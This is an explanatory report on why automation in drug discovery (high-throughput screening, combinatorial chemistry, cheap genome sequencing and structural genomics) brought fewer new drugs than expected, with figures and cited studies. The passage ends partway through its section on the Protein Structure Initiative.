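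Pfizer was one of the first companies to screen on a large scale. *Origin and evolution of high throughput screening* reports that Pfizer's laboratory started at 800 compounds a week and reached 7,200 by 1989. At that rate, it could test all the compounds from an old five-year project in less than a working day. By 1992, screening supplied the starting points for about 40% of the company's discovery projects. Jack Scannell and co-authors estimated in 2012 that testing a library against a protein had also become ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s.

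The later steps were much slower. In 1996 the same Pfizer laboratory tested 90 compounds a week for how the body would process them, about one-eightieth of the 1989 screening rate. This did not necessarily cause a backlog, since only the better compounds needed these tests.

Redesigning the hits was a more serious limit. The 2022 review *On drug discovery against infectious diseases and academic medicinal chemistry contributions* notes that laboratories can screen millions of compounds in a few months, but making a handful of variants of one hit can take months if the chemistry is difficult. A project may need up to thousands of variants, with no guarantee of success.

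Even without a queue, faster screening could not have brought drugs to patients much sooner, because the later stages take most of the time. The larger hope was that more hits would mean better drugs, or drugs for targets nobody had been able to attack before.

### GSK's search for new antibiotics

Bacteria looked like a good place to try this. In 1995 scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium, so companies could now go through all of its genes in search of targets. David Payne and three colleagues described GSK's attempt in *Drugs for bad bugs* (2007). It ran from 1995 to 2001, and Hopkins and colleagues give the numbers for each stage:

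| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Bacterial genes evaluated | over 300 |
| Genes that bacteria proved unable to live without | 160 |
| Screening campaigns | 70 |
| Campaigns that gave hits | 16 |
| Campaigns that led to a lead | 5 |
| Lead series still in progress in 2007 | 1 |

Patrick Vallance, who later ran GSK's research, compared the 7% success rate with an industry average of 80% for finding leads across all diseases. According to Vallance (2014), Pfizer did no better, finding 4 leads from 62 screens. AstraZeneca ran another 65 campaigns between 2001 and 2010. The 2025 review *Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance* describes the success rates of both GSK and AstraZeneca as rather moderate.

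The screens found compounds that bound tightly to bacterial proteins, but many of these compounds could not get through the membranes of living bacteria, or the bacteria pumped them out again. Lewis (2013), in *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery*, also gives poor penetration as a reason why screening failed. The screens could not detect this problem because an enzyme in a well has no membrane around it. The collections were also poorly suited to finding antibiotics, which are often large, complicated molecules. The 2020 review *Antibacterial Discovery* points out that company libraries contained very little that resembled them.

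Hopkins and colleagues put much of the blame on the choice of targets. They estimate that drug-like molecules can affect only about 15% of an organism's proteins and that about 19% of genes are individually essential. If the two properties are unrelated, fewer than 3% of proteins have both. A bacterium with 4,000 genes would then have a little over 100 possible targets, and fewer if the drug has to work against many species.

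They also argue that looking for single essential genes was a mistake. Penicillin and its relatives work by blocking at least two of a group of similar proteins, and bacteria can lose several of these proteins one at a time without harm. A company that considered only genes that are essential on their own would have rejected the targets of some of the most successful antibiotics.

*48,015 → 0* (Bradford, 2024) describes a later screen that tried to fix two of these problems. Researchers at GARDP, a non-profit that develops antibiotics, tested 48,015 compounds on live bacteria, so a compound had to get inside to count as a hit. They had also chosen most of the compounds using rules that predict which molecules can enter bacteria and stay there. They confirmed two hits, but neither was good enough to become a lead. It was a harsh test, because the screen used drug-resistant strains of two very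 difficult species. GARDP has since screened about 192,000 compounds, and 22 of its 70 projects were still active in 2024.

Antibiotic discovery was already in trouble before robotic screening, so the failure of screening to revive it does not show that companies would have found more antibiotics without the robots. Lewis notes that nearly all antibiotics in use today are, or derive from, compounds discovered between the 1940s and 1960s, mostly in soil bacteria. Researchers gave up on that source because they kept finding the same substances. The 2024 review *Integrating bacterial molecular genetics with chemical biology for renewed antibacterial drug discovery* estimates that finding one more antibiotic would now require screening about 10 million new bacterial species.

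The antibacterial campaigns are the best-documented failure of high-throughput screening, but they are close to a worst case, because compounds get into bacteria less easily than into human cells. Vallance's 80% figure suggests that screens for other diseases usually did produce leads, though not necessarily drugs.

### Sorafenib and the count of approved drugs

For years, sorafenib, a Bayer cancer drug that reached the US market in 2005, was the only approved drug that Newman and Cragg could trace to a combinatorial library. Their second is ataluren, which the European Union approved in 2014 for a muscle-wasting disease. The European Commission declined to renew that approval in 2025 because later trials had not confirmed the benefit. Newman and Cragg also mention vemurafenib (2011), whose developers built it up from very small molecules called fragments. Newman and Cragg regard this method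 as a variation on combinatorial chemistry.

Chemists also had to redesign library compounds by hand to reach sorafenib. Bayer and its partner Onyx screened about 200,000 compounds against a protein that helps tumours grow, and found one that blocked it weakly. The chemists improved this compound until they got stuck. They then made a library of about 1,000 related compounds, found a variant they could improve further, and continued redesigning until they reached sorafenib.

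The count of two leaves out most of what combinatorial chemistry is good for, because Newman and Cragg include a drug only if its basic structure first came from a library. They consider the method unmatched for improving structures already known to be active, and write that chemists have used it this way on many recently approved drugs. The total of 1,881 also includes vaccines, proteins and drugs that companies discovered before the method existed, so "two in 1,881" makes it look worse than it was. Even so, two is very few for a method that companies used for most of those 39 years. The count does not measure the success of high-throughput screening, because many screening hits came from older compounds in company collections.

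### Why large libraries contained so few drugs

Estimates of how many drug-like molecules could exist start at around 10²⁶, and some are many orders of magnitude higher. A library of a million compounds covers at most one in 10²⁰ of them. Such a library can still be useful because similar molecules often behave similarly, so it only needs to contain something close to a good drug. But combinatorial libraries consisted of closely related compounds. If 8,000 compounds share the same core and differ only in what chemists attached to it, they all fall within one small part of the range of possible molecules.

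Buying or exchanging libraries helped less than expected because companies used the same suppliers and the same convenient reactions, so their collections overlapped. Ten companies that each held a million compounds had far fewer than ten million different compounds among them.

Many of the molecules were also unlikely to work as pills. In 1997 Christopher Lipinski and colleagues at Pfizer published the "rule of five", so called because all its limits are multiples of five. The body is likely to absorb a compound poorly if it has:

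- a molecular weight above 500 (a carbon atom weighs 12)
- more than 5 hydrogen-bond donors, which are groups such as OH that cling to water
- more than 10 hydrogen-bond acceptors, mostly oxygen and nitrogen atoms
- a logP above 5, meaning that it dissolves over 100,000 times as well in an oily solvent as in water

Combinatorial compounds easily exceed the first limit, because each block added to multiply the number of compounds also makes each compound heavier. A core with a molecular weight of 150 and three attached blocks of 130 each comes to 540, and a fourth block brings it to 670.

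The rule has many exceptions. Lipinski excluded from it natural products and molecules that the body actively carries into cells. Newman and Cragg cite a list of 26 drugs based on natural products, approved between 1981 and 2011, that do not meet it. A company that applied the rule strictly would have rejected some good drugs along with many bad compounds.

Screens made the problem worse by selecting for potency alone. Heavy, greasy molecules tend to bind tightly to proteins, so they rank near the top when compounds are sorted by binding strength. The 2024 review of antibacterial research mentions a bias towards tight-binding, fat-soluble compounds. Vincent and colleagues observe that drugs have become considerably heavier since companies began to search by target. Some older drugs discovered through their effects in animals are much smaller, such as ibuprofen (molecular weight 206) and memantine,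 a dementia drug (179). In a modern screen against a protein, molecules of that size would often look like weak hits that still needed a lot of work.

### Searching a fixed library or redesigning a molecule

The old loop could find the best molecule with far fewer compounds than a random library. Suppose a molecule has six positions, and a chemist can attach any of 20 chemical groups at each. That allows 20⁶, or 64 million, different molecules. A library of one million of these, picked at random, has a 1.6% chance of containing the best one. A chemist who works on one position at a time, testing all 20 groups there and keeping the best, will finish after 120 compounds. If the positions do not influence one another, the result is the best of all 64 million molecules.

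In real molecules the positions influence one another, so the chemist may reach a compound that no single change can improve, although changing two positions together would. And although the library contains only 1.6% of the 64 million compounds, its best member would typically rank about 64th among them. A big library can therefore do well on a single, well-measured property.

A drug needs many properties, and the chemist can change the test between rounds. If a compound turns out to be toxic to the liver in the tenth round, the chemist can address that in the eleventh. A screen, by contrast, ranks every compound by a measure the biologists chose before they began. If that measure poorly predicts how well a drug will work in patients, testing more compounds adds little.

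The loop needs a starting point, though, and for many new targets nobody knew a single active molecule. A large library can supply one that no chemist would have thought of. In practice, companies used a screen to find hits and then the old loop to improve them. Automation gave chemists many more starting points, but they still had to work on each one in rounds, and combinatorial methods could speed up those rounds only where the reactions suited them. This is probably the main reason the huge increase in compounds had so little effect on the number of drugs.

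### The case for screening

In the early 2000s, critics began to blame screening for the industry's falling productivity, which was arguably too soon. Defenders whom McGee interviewed for a trade magazine said that the investments of the previous 15 years were only just maturing. McGee also reports a survey that found 104 drugs from high-throughput screening in human trials or on the market by October 2005, up from 74 in 2004. Around 13 of these would win approval if about one in eight succeeded, as the success rates of Sertkaya and colleagues would suggest.

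In 2011 a group of screening specialists, mostly from large drug companies, published a longer defence. They argued that screening is one tool among several and listed approved drugs that had begun as screening hits, including maraviroc for HIV, sitagliptin for diabetes and eltrombopag for a shortage of blood platelets. All three came to market between 2006 and 2008, more than 15 years after Pfizer had begun testing thousands of compounds a week. Screening clearly led to useful medicines, though other methods might have produced some of them a few years later.

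According to Newman and Cragg, companies also moved from very large combinatorial collections to focused libraries of about 100 to 3,000 compounds, often with features borrowed from natural products. If a smaller library gives as many good leads as a huge one, much of the earlier increase in library size added very little.

DNA-encoded libraries, by contrast, became even larger. Chemists still split and pool, but at each step they also attach a short piece of DNA that identifies the block they added. They can then put the whole library into one tube with the target protein, wash away everything that does not bind and read the DNA of what is left. This solves the old problem of telling the compounds apart, and testing millions of them no longer takes thousands of plates. But the usual version selects only for binding, so it may well favour the same sort of compounds that disappointed in earlier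 screens.

*Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance* describes an attempt to avoid this. Researchers put compounds made of three parts on 85,000 DNA-labelled beads and used light to release them next to living bacteria. Compounds from 97 beads stopped the bacteria from growing. Some of these compounds contained part of a fluoroquinolone, a type of antibiotic that doctors have used for decades.

### Testing on proteins or on whole cells

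Some researchers think that the robots were fine and that companies gave them the wrong test. In 2011 two of them classified the 259 drugs that the FDA had approved between 1999 and 2008. They separated first-in-class drugs, which work in a new way, from followers, which work like an existing drug. For drugs that are small molecules, they compared target-based discovery with phenotypic discovery, which means looking for an effect on whole cells or animals without choosing a target first:

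| | Target-based | Phenotypic |
|---|---|---|
| First-in-class drugs | 17 | 28 |
| Followers | 83 | 30 |

This surprised many people because the industry had focused on targets throughout that period. Target-based methods seemed better at producing more versions of known drugs than at finding new kinds.

Three Novartis scientists disagreed in 2014. They looked at 113 first-in-class drugs from 1999 to 2013 and credited 78 to target-based discovery. Part of the difference comes from counting 33 biologics, such as antibodies, as target-based. Excluding biologics leaves 45 target-based drugs and 33 others. The scientists also defined phenotypic screening more strictly, as testing many compounds without a target in mind. Only 8 of the 33 other drugs met that definition. The remaining 25 came from chemists who started with a compound whose effects they already knew, much as in the old loop.

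Their best argument is that a count ending in 2008 mostly compares methods from the 1980s, so it provides little evidence about the large screens of the late 1990s. All but four of the 33 drugs originated before 1985, when the tools for target-based discovery hardly existed. The median time from first idea to approval was 20 years for target-based first-in-class drugs and 25 years for the others.

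Neither count shows which method gives more drugs for the same effort, because nobody knows how many projects of each kind failed. If 80% of projects had been target-based, 17 target-based drugs and 28 phenotypic ones would make phenotypic projects more than six times as productive. If only 40% had been target-based, the two methods would be nearly equal. The relevant percentage is from the years when the projects began, and it was probably much lower in 1980 than in 2000.

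Vincent and colleagues, who favour phenotypic methods, concede that many of the older successes came from animals, patients or luck rather than planned screens of cells. But they describe newer drugs that did come from planned screens. One screen used cells containing parts of the hepatitis C virus and led to daclatasvir, which acts on a viral protein with no known enzyme activity. Drug combinations that include a drug of this type now clear the virus in over 90% of patients.

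Researchers screened compounds on cells with the faulty protein that causes cystic fibrosis. Some compounds, including ivacaftor, made the protein work better. Others unexpectedly helped it fold correctly and reach the cell surface, an effect that a test on the purified protein would probably have missed. A combination of three drugs from this work, approved in 2019, suits about 90% of people with cystic fibrosis.

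## The fall in genome sequencing costs, 2001–2026

Sequencing a genome means finding the order of the chemical letters A, C, G and T in an organism's DNA. A human genome has about 3 billion of them. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimated that the cost per genome at the laboratories it funded fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $562 in May 2022, or about 170,000-fold. At the pace of Moore's law, the cost would have fallen about 1,300-fold.

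In drug development, sequencing comes even earlier than screening, because it helps researchers choose the target. Most of its quick benefits came from uses that don't require a new drug.

### From Sanger sequencing to massively parallel machines

Frederick Sanger published the first widely used method in 1977. The Human Genome Project, the international effort that produced the first human sequence, used an automated version:

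1. A chemist copies a piece of DNA many times and mixes in a few altered letters that stop the copying wherever they land. Each of the four altered letters carries a dye of a different colour.
2. This gives copies of every possible length, each ending in a coloured letter.
3. An electric field pulls the copies through a thin tube of gel. Shorter copies move faster, so they come out in order of length.
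4. A laser detects the colour of each copy as it passes, and the colours spell out the sequence.

In each run, one tube reads one piece of about 500 to 600 letters. For a reliable result, laboratories read each part of the genome about six times, which takes about 33 million pieces. A machine with 96 tubes would have to run about 340,000 times to read them all. Automation made each run cheaper, but every additional piece still required a separate reaction and a separate read in a tube.

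Massively parallel sequencing, which reached the market in 2005, removed this limit. In the version that came to dominate, from the company Illumina, a laboratory breaks the DNA into short fragments, fixes them to a glass surface and copies each one into a tiny cluster. The machine then repeats a short cycle:

1. It washes all four letters over the surface. Each letter carries a coloured dye and a chemical cap, so that only one can attach to each fragment.
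2. It photographs the surface. The colour of each cluster gives the next letter of that fragment.
3. It removes the dyes and caps.

One photograph captures a letter from every cluster. The chemicals for a cycle cost much the same whether the surface holds a million clusters or a hundred million, so the cost per letter fell as engineers packed the clusters more tightly. The gain was in throughput rather than the speed of each run. A run on a Sanger machine took an hour or two, while UMGC, the University of Minnesota's sequencing centre, lists a run time of about 20 hours for its newest machine, which reads up to 20 billion fragments at once.

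The early machines read only 75 to 150 letters per fragment. Short fragments are harder to place, so laboratories read each part of the genome about 30 times instead of six and matched the fragments to the sequence the Human Genome Project had already produced. Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost per letter fell about 4,600-fold, but the cost per genome fell only about 920-fold because laboratories now read five times as many letters per genome.

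### What the price includes

| Date | NHGRI estimate per genome | Fall since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | – |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 13-fold |
| October 2008 | $343,000 | 21-fold |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | 44-fold |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | 6-fold |
| May 2022 | $562 | 2-fold |

The institute calculated these prices by multiplying its laboratories' average cost per million letters of DNA by the number of letters that would have to be sequenced for a human genome, as Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. Until 2009, the laboratories mostly sequenced things other than human genomes.

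The estimates behind the best-known graph in genomics cover the labour, chemicals, machines and overheads for sequencing, the stage that engineers automated. They exclude quality checks, the development of new methods and most of the data analysis that comes next, including finding and interpreting variants.

In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a "$60 genome". UMGC, which uses the company's machines, says the $60 covers only the raw chemicals. Science's *A $100 genome?* (2022) reported the same objection to the company's earlier price of $100. UMGC charges the university's researchers at least $3,204 for a full run of 10 billion or more fragments, enough for about 33 human genomes. That is nearly $100 each, before sample preparation. Human Longevity (2026) sells a clinical-grade genome to the public for $599. These are different services, but the chemicals are now a small part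 of what a patient pays.

### What scientists promised in 2000

On June 26, 2000, President Clinton announced the first survey of the human genome and said that doctors would increasingly be able to cure diseases like Alzheimer's and cancer "in coming years" (White House, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England*, 2000). Craig Venter, whose company Celera had sequenced the genome in competition with the public project, saw at least the potential for cancer deaths to fall to zero "during our lifetimes".

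Francis Collins, who led the public project, was more specific. The forecasts below come from *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, which he wrote with McKusick and Jegalian soon after the announcement.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First genes for some of the most common diseases | 2005–2008 | On time, but with far more genes per disease than expected |
| Predictive tests for many common conditions | 2010 | Companies sold them, but most predicted little |
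| Genetic tests before prescribing as standard practice for many drugs | 2020 | Routine for a limited number of drugs |
| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness | 2020 | Very few |
| A genetic profile of every tumour, with treatment to match | 2020 | Profiles became common, but matching drugs helped a minority |

The forecast of how many genes matter was especially far off. Collins and colleagues wrote that researchers expected five to ten genes, perhaps more, to be involved in diabetes. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) count 862 genes linked to type 2 diabetes in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*. If a disease depends on hundreds of genes with tiny effects, a test of any one of them predicts almost nothing, and it is much harder to tell which one a drug should target.

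In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) judged that a list of predictions for 2010 had all come true, with some caveats. But the list came from an old slide, and its predictions were milder than the article's, with tests for "a dozen conditions" rather than for many common ones. Collins also admitted that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. In June that year, Wade (2010) reported in *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures* that after ten years of work geneticists still had little idea where to find the genetic causes of common diseases.

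### Interpreting variants

The first new limit was working out which differences between genomes matter. Suppose a child has severe epilepsy and delayed development, and a laboratory sequences the child and both parents. The counts in this example are typical orders of magnitude, not data from a real patient.

| Variants that remain | Number |
|---|---|
| All differences from the reference genome | 4–5 million |
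| Those that are rare in the population | about 100,000 |
| Those that also change a protein | a few hundred |
| Those that are also new in the child, or that damage both copies of a gene | about 10 |
| Those that are also in a gene that fits the symptoms | 1–3 |

Software can do almost all of this within hours, but it might discard the causal variant if that variant is one of the many that change no protein.

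Finally, a person has to decide whether a candidate variant explains the child's illness. Suppose the variant changes a single building block of a protein, and other damage to the same gene is known to cause epilepsy. This change may still be harmless. The laboratory can search databases for other patients with the same change, which takes minutes. If there are none, a research group can put the change into cells and measure whether the protein still works, which can take months. A clinical geneticist also has to judge whether the child's symptoms match those caused by known damage to the gene.

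Laboratories sort variants into five classes, from benign to pathogenic. The middle class is the variant of uncertain significance, which doctors should not use as a basis for treatment. In a 2023 study of about 1.7 million people tested by the US company Invitae, 41% had at least one such variant. Tests that covered more genes found more of them. Cheap sequencing therefore creates a backlog in interpreting variants, since almost every new genome contains rare ones that nobody has studied.

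Sequencing more people also helps to reduce the backlog of uncertain variants, because a variant found in many healthy adults is unlikely to cause a severe childhood disease. In the Invitae data, the laboratory reclassified some uncertain variants and judged about 80% of those to be benign or probably benign, after an average wait of two and a half years.

In their 2019 critique, *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*, Joyner and Paneth criticize genomics because laboratories often have to reclassify variants they had called harmful, and because risk estimates fall as researchers find more healthy carriers. Both are real problems for families who have already acted on a result. But the later estimates are more accurate, and laboratories could make them only because sequencing had become cheap.

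AI has also sped up part of this work. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense predicted whether each of 71 million possible single changes to human proteins is harmful, and its predictions were clear for 89% of them. A prediction alone does not normally settle a diagnosis, because laboratories weigh it with other evidence.

### From an association to a causal gene

For common diseases, researchers mostly use genome-wide association studies. These compare common variants in many thousands of people with and without a disease to find those that are more frequent in the patients. The Human Genome Project made these studies possible, but whole-genome sequencing did not, because they usually rely on cheap chips that test known positions.

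An association points to a stretch of DNA, often with several genes in it. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so dozens can show the same statistical link even when only one has an effect. Most associated variants lie outside genes and may control a gene some distance away. In 2007 researchers found that variants inside the gene FTO were associated with obesity, and many laboratories began to study FTO. In 2015 another group reported that the variants act at least partly through two other genes, IRX3 and IRX5, hundreds of thousands of letters away.

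Software now ranks the likely genes at each location by score. When Minikel and colleagues applied such scores to a large diabetes study, one gene got more than half of the total score at only 27% of the locations. For the rest, researchers would need more evidence, such as experiments that switch each candidate on or off in the right type of cell, and they may not know which type that is.

### From a gene to a treatment

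Most of the work of developing a treatment can remain after the gene behind a disease is found. Collins estimates that several laboratories spent years and $50 million finding the cystic fibrosis gene, which they identified in 1989. By 2010, Collins writes, a good graduate student could have done it in a few days. Regulators approved ivacaftor, the first drug to act on the faulty protein, in 2012 and a three-drug combination in 2019. If the search for the gene took five years, about 35 years passed between the start of the search and the approval of the combination. Finding the gene instantly would have cut that to about 30 years, making the whole process only about 1.17 times as fast.

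Sickle cell disease took even longer. Biochemists identified the faulty building block in the protein haemoglobin in the 1950s. Association studies in 2007 and 2008 then linked another gene, BCL11A, to how much fetal haemoglobin adults keep making, which can stand in for the faulty form. In late 2023 British and US regulators approved Casgevy, which edits a patient's blood stem cells so that they make less of the BCL11A protein. The association studies supplied the target, but the treatment also needed the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which was not usable until 2012. Treatment still requires chemotherapy and a long hospital stay, which greatly limits how many patients can get it.

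### Where cheap sequencing sped things up

Rare-disease diagnosis improved the most. Previously, doctors often spent years testing one suspected gene after another. In a British and Irish study reported in 2023, sequencing the genes of children with severe developmental disorders led to a diagnosis for about 41% of 13,449 families. In the pilot of England's 100,000 Genomes Project, which included a wider range of rare diseases, the figure was 25%. About a quarter of those diagnoses had immediate consequences for the care of the patient or relatives.

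For every 100 families in the pilot, 25 got a diagnosis and about six got an immediate change in care. The other 19 could at least stop searching for a diagnosis, and some could use the result to plan another pregnancy. Joyner and Paneth accept that sequencing has improved the evaluation of many patients with rare diseases, but stress that few treatments have followed.

Prenatal screening is an unusually clear success because it mostly skips interpretation. A pregnant woman's blood contains loose fragments of DNA, and roughly 10% of them come from the pregnancy. About 1.3% of all fragments normally come from chromosome 21. If the fetus has Down's syndrome, it has three copies of that chromosome instead of two, and the share rises to about 1.37%. Detecting this takes a very large count:

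| Fragments read | Expected from chromosome 21 | Expected with Down's syndrome | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 130 | 137 | ±11 |
| 10 million | 130,000 | 136,500 | ±360 |

With 10,000 fragments, random variation hides the difference. Reading 10 million was impractical with Sanger machines. Companies began to sell the test in 2011, a few years after the new machines arrived. In a 2015 trial with almost 16,000 women, the test found all 38 cases of Down's syndrome, while standard screening found 30. It also gave false alarms in 0.06% of unaffected pregnancies, compared with 5.4% for standard screening. Doctors still confirm a positive result with a sample from the womb before anyone acts on it.

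Scientists published the genome of the SARS virus in 2003, about five months after the outbreak began. They published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, less than two weeks after China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases, which let companies design tests and vaccines almost immediately. Laboratories later shared more than 15 million genomes of the COVID-19 virus. At the 2001 cost per letter, reading each genome six times would have cost about $950, or over $14 billion for all of them.

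Genomic tracking does not stop an outbreak by itself. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, within two weeks of collecting the first samples, and it still spread around the world. In many poorer countries, the main obstacles to tracking are still a lack of equipment and trained staff. *The £££ Problem in Genomic Surveillance* (Morgan, 2026) describes a method that researchers tested in Zimbabwe on the bacterium that causes syphilis. The method sequences only the most informative parts of the genome, for an estimated £12.47 per sample.

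Cancer drugs are a more mixed case. *Moving Precision Oncology Forward Amid Myths and Misconceptions* (2018) estimates that 8.33% of US cancer patients were eligible for a drug matched to their tumour's genome in 2018, and that 4.90% would benefit. Both shares had been growing by about half a percentage point a year.

Cheap sequencing does not account for all of that. In 2010 Collins cited trastuzumab, imatinib, gefitinib and erlotinib as successes, but scientists had known the targets of all four since the 1980s. Vemurafenib is a better example. In 2002 a British project that systematically sequenced cancer genes found that many melanomas share a mutation in the gene BRAF, and the drug reached the US market nine years later. Today sequencing helps mainly by identifying which patients an existing drug suits.

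### Do drugs with genetic support succeed more often?

If people born with a less active version of a gene rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein has a better chance of preventing that disease. In 2015 Matthew Nelson and colleagues checked how often drug projects had genetic evidence of this kind. According to *Human genetics as a model for target validation*, 2% of projects that had not reached human trials had it, compared with 8.2% of approved drugs. Nelson and colleagues estimated from this that genetic support roughly doubles a project's chance of success.

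Minikel and colleagues repeated the analysis with more data, covering 29,476 pairs of drug targets and diseases. They found that projects with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from Phase I to the market. The ratio was 3.7 for diseases caused by a single gene, where researchers usually know which gene is responsible.

There are reasons to be careful with these ratios. A successful drug may prompt geneticists to study its target, which would make the genetic support look like a cause of the success. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that the 2015 analysis did not single out projects that had started from genetic evidence, so it is unclear how much choosing targets this way would help. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested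 whether earlier genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for single-gene diseases. The 2.6 estimate is also hard to reproduce because it relies on a commercial database, as *ct-validation* notes.

Even if genetic support makes success 2.6 times as likely, it has had little effect on total output so far, because only 4.8% of the combinations in active trials had it. The other 95.2% succeed at the ordinary rate, so the overall success rate is 0.952 + 0.048 × 2.6 = 1.08 times the ordinary rate, a gain of 8%. If half of the combinations had genetic support and the ratio stayed at 2.6, the overall rate would be about two thirds higher than it is now.

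The advantage is greatest in Phases II and III and smallest in Phase I. That makes sense because genetics provides evidence about whether acting on the target will help, but it doesn't show how to make a molecule that reaches the right tissue without poisoning the patient. It also doesn't make trials much shorter, so the gain is mostly a lower cost per drug.

A genetic link is also far from a guarantee that a gene will make a good drug target. In type 2 diabetes, approved drugs act on 4 of the 19 genes linked to single-gene forms of the disease. Minikel and colleagues count only three more targets of approved drugs among the 862 genes identified by association studies.

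### Did sequencing fail, or did it need more time?

Joyner and Paneth argue that the basic assumptions were wrong. Common diseases depend on hundreds of genetic variants that together explain little about who gets ill, and family history, income or body weight often predict disease as well or better. They found no effect of the Human Genome Project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health, and want more research money to go to problems such as obesity and opioid addiction.

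Joyner made a similar case in a newspaper. A letter in reply, reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project, said "We think he's wrong" and gave the example of Xalkori, a drug for patients with the most common type of lung cancer whose tumours have a change in the gene ALK. They make up roughly 5% of patients with that cancer, or about 10,000 Americans a year. If each gained three years of life, the total gain would be 30,000 years. Spread over about 3 million deaths, that would raise average life expectancy by about four days, too little to notice in national statistics. Life expectancy is therefore a poor test of whether sequencing produces useful medicine, although it is a fair test of Clinton's promise.

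One response in Issues in Science and Technology's *Precision Medicine and Individual Health* makes a related distinction between treatments for people at high risk, which are meant to improve those individuals' health, and measures such as putting less sodium in salt, which do more for whole populations. This is a good argument for funding both, though it also supports much of the critics' point about public health.

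The critics seem right about predicting common diseases. The forecasters of 2000 expected a disease like diabetes to involve roughly five to ten genes, but it involves hundreds, and waiting longer will not change that. A score that adds up thousands of variants predicts better than single genes do, but to be useful it must also improve on what a doctor can learn from age, blood pressure and family history. Scannell similarly finds in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that genetic methods have helped much more with rare diseases than with common ones, and connects this to the rise in drug approvals since 2010.

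In 2019 it was too early to judge the effect of cheaper sequencing on drug development. Minikel and colleagues cite an average of 13 years from a genetic discovery to the first trial and 21 years to approval. Large association studies began around 2007, so their first drugs would arrive around 2028 on average, though Casgevy arrived well before that. These averages are uncertain because they are based on few drugs, mostly for single-gene diseases. There is little sign yet that companies have changed how they choose targets. Genetic support was only slightly more common among active projects (4.8%) than among abandoned ones (4.2%), and companies had tested in humans only about 1% of the genetically supported combinations of drug target and disease.

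## The Protein Structure Initiative and automated crystallography, 2000–2021

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Genome sequencing gave biologists the order of the amino acids in huge numbers of proteins, but not their shapes. In 2000 the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) started the Protein Structure Initiative to close this gap. It paid for structural genomics, which means determining protein structures in bulk with standardised, automated methods.

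The initiative ran until 2015, cost about $1 billion and produced more than 9,400 structures. It made structures cheaper, but few biologists used them at the time, and a panel of outside experts judged the large centres a poor use of money. The structures later became part of the data used to train AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes.

### How crystallographers find a structure

Most known structures come from X-ray crystallography, which works like this:

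1. Clone: researchers copy the gene for the protein and insert it into a small ring of DNA that bacteria can take up.
2. Express: the bacteria read the gene and make the protein.
3. Purify: researchers break the cells open and separate the protein from thousands of others.
4. Crystallise: they mix tiny drops of the protein with hundreds of different solutions and wait, often for weeks, for the molecules to line up in a crystal.
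5. Collect data: they send X-rays through the crystal and record the pattern of spots that comes out. The best X-rays come from synchrotrons, which are large ring-shaped particle accelerators.
6. Solve: the spots show how strong each scattered wave is, but not how the waves line up with one another. Researchers get this missing information from heavy atoms that they have put into the protein, or from the known structure of a similar protein. Software then calculates where the atoms are.

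Structural genomics centres had to speed up all of these technologies, whereas sequencing centres had to speed up only one. NIGMS's *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel*, from December 2007, describes the pipeline as almost fully automated for proteins that were easy to work with. Robots purified proteins, set up the crystallisation drops and placed crystals in the X-ray beam, and software quickly turned good data into a structure. At one California synchrotron, about 75% of users were by then collecting their data from their own laboratories.

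In the early 1990s, Andrzej Joachimiak and six colleagues spent more than two years on the structure of GroEL, a large protein that helps other proteins fold. By 2008 he led one of the initiative's centres, which solved about 180 structures a year, and he estimated that it could solve a structure as complex as GroEL's in about two months (Science, 2008).

### Budget, output and cost per structure

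| Phase | Funding | Total structures by the end | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-1, 2000–2005 | $341 million | over 1,100 | Build the pipelines |
| PSI-2, 2005–2010 | $425 million (projected) | over 4,800 | Solve one protein from each large family |
| PSI:Biology, 2010–2015 | up to $290 million | over 9,400 | Work on proteins chosen with biologists |

The first two budgets come from the 2007 panel and the third from Technology Networks' *NIH Grants Will Advance Studies of the Form and Function of Proteins*. The structure counts come from *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021). In its list of the 20 largest programmes, the initiative's own centres account for only about 6,900 structures, so the count of 9,400 may include work by partners.

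Several people estimated the cost of one structure:

- $211,000 on average at the nine pilot centres between 2000 and early 2005, and $138,000 in the last of those years, according to Chandonia and Brenner, in *The Impact of Structural Genomics* (2006)
- $87,000 at the four best centres in 2005, a figure from the initiative's head that Perkel, in *Structural bio meeting folds*, passes on
- $66,000 in 2008, according to supporters whom Science quotes

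NIGMS estimated that an ordinary laboratory spent $250,000 to $300,000 per structure, so by 2008 the cost seemed to have fallen by about three quarters.

The $66,000 figure seems to leave out much of the programme's cost. The whole initiative cost about $80 million a year and added 747 structures in the year to July 2007, or $107,000 for each. The comparison with ordinary laboratories also favours the centres, because ordinary laboratories' grants pay for training and for research into what the protein does. The 2007 panel thought that between half and two thirds of such a laboratory's funding went to comparable work. On that basis, an ordinary structure cost $125,000 to $200,000, somewhere between 1.2 and 3 times as much as one from the centres.

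Ordinary laboratories also tackled larger proteins. Chandonia and Brenner calculated that the laboratory of Thomas Steitz, who worked on the ribosome (the cell's machine for making proteins), spent about $166,000 per structure. Its structures contained an average of 12 different chains, so each chain cost about $14,000. That was less than a quarter of the cost at the most efficient automated centre.

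### Where the proteins dropped out

The Protein Structure Initiative's tracking archive lists over 350,000 proteins that 35 centres declared as targets. Even if each of the 9,400 structures came from a different target, fewer than 3% of targets led to a structure.

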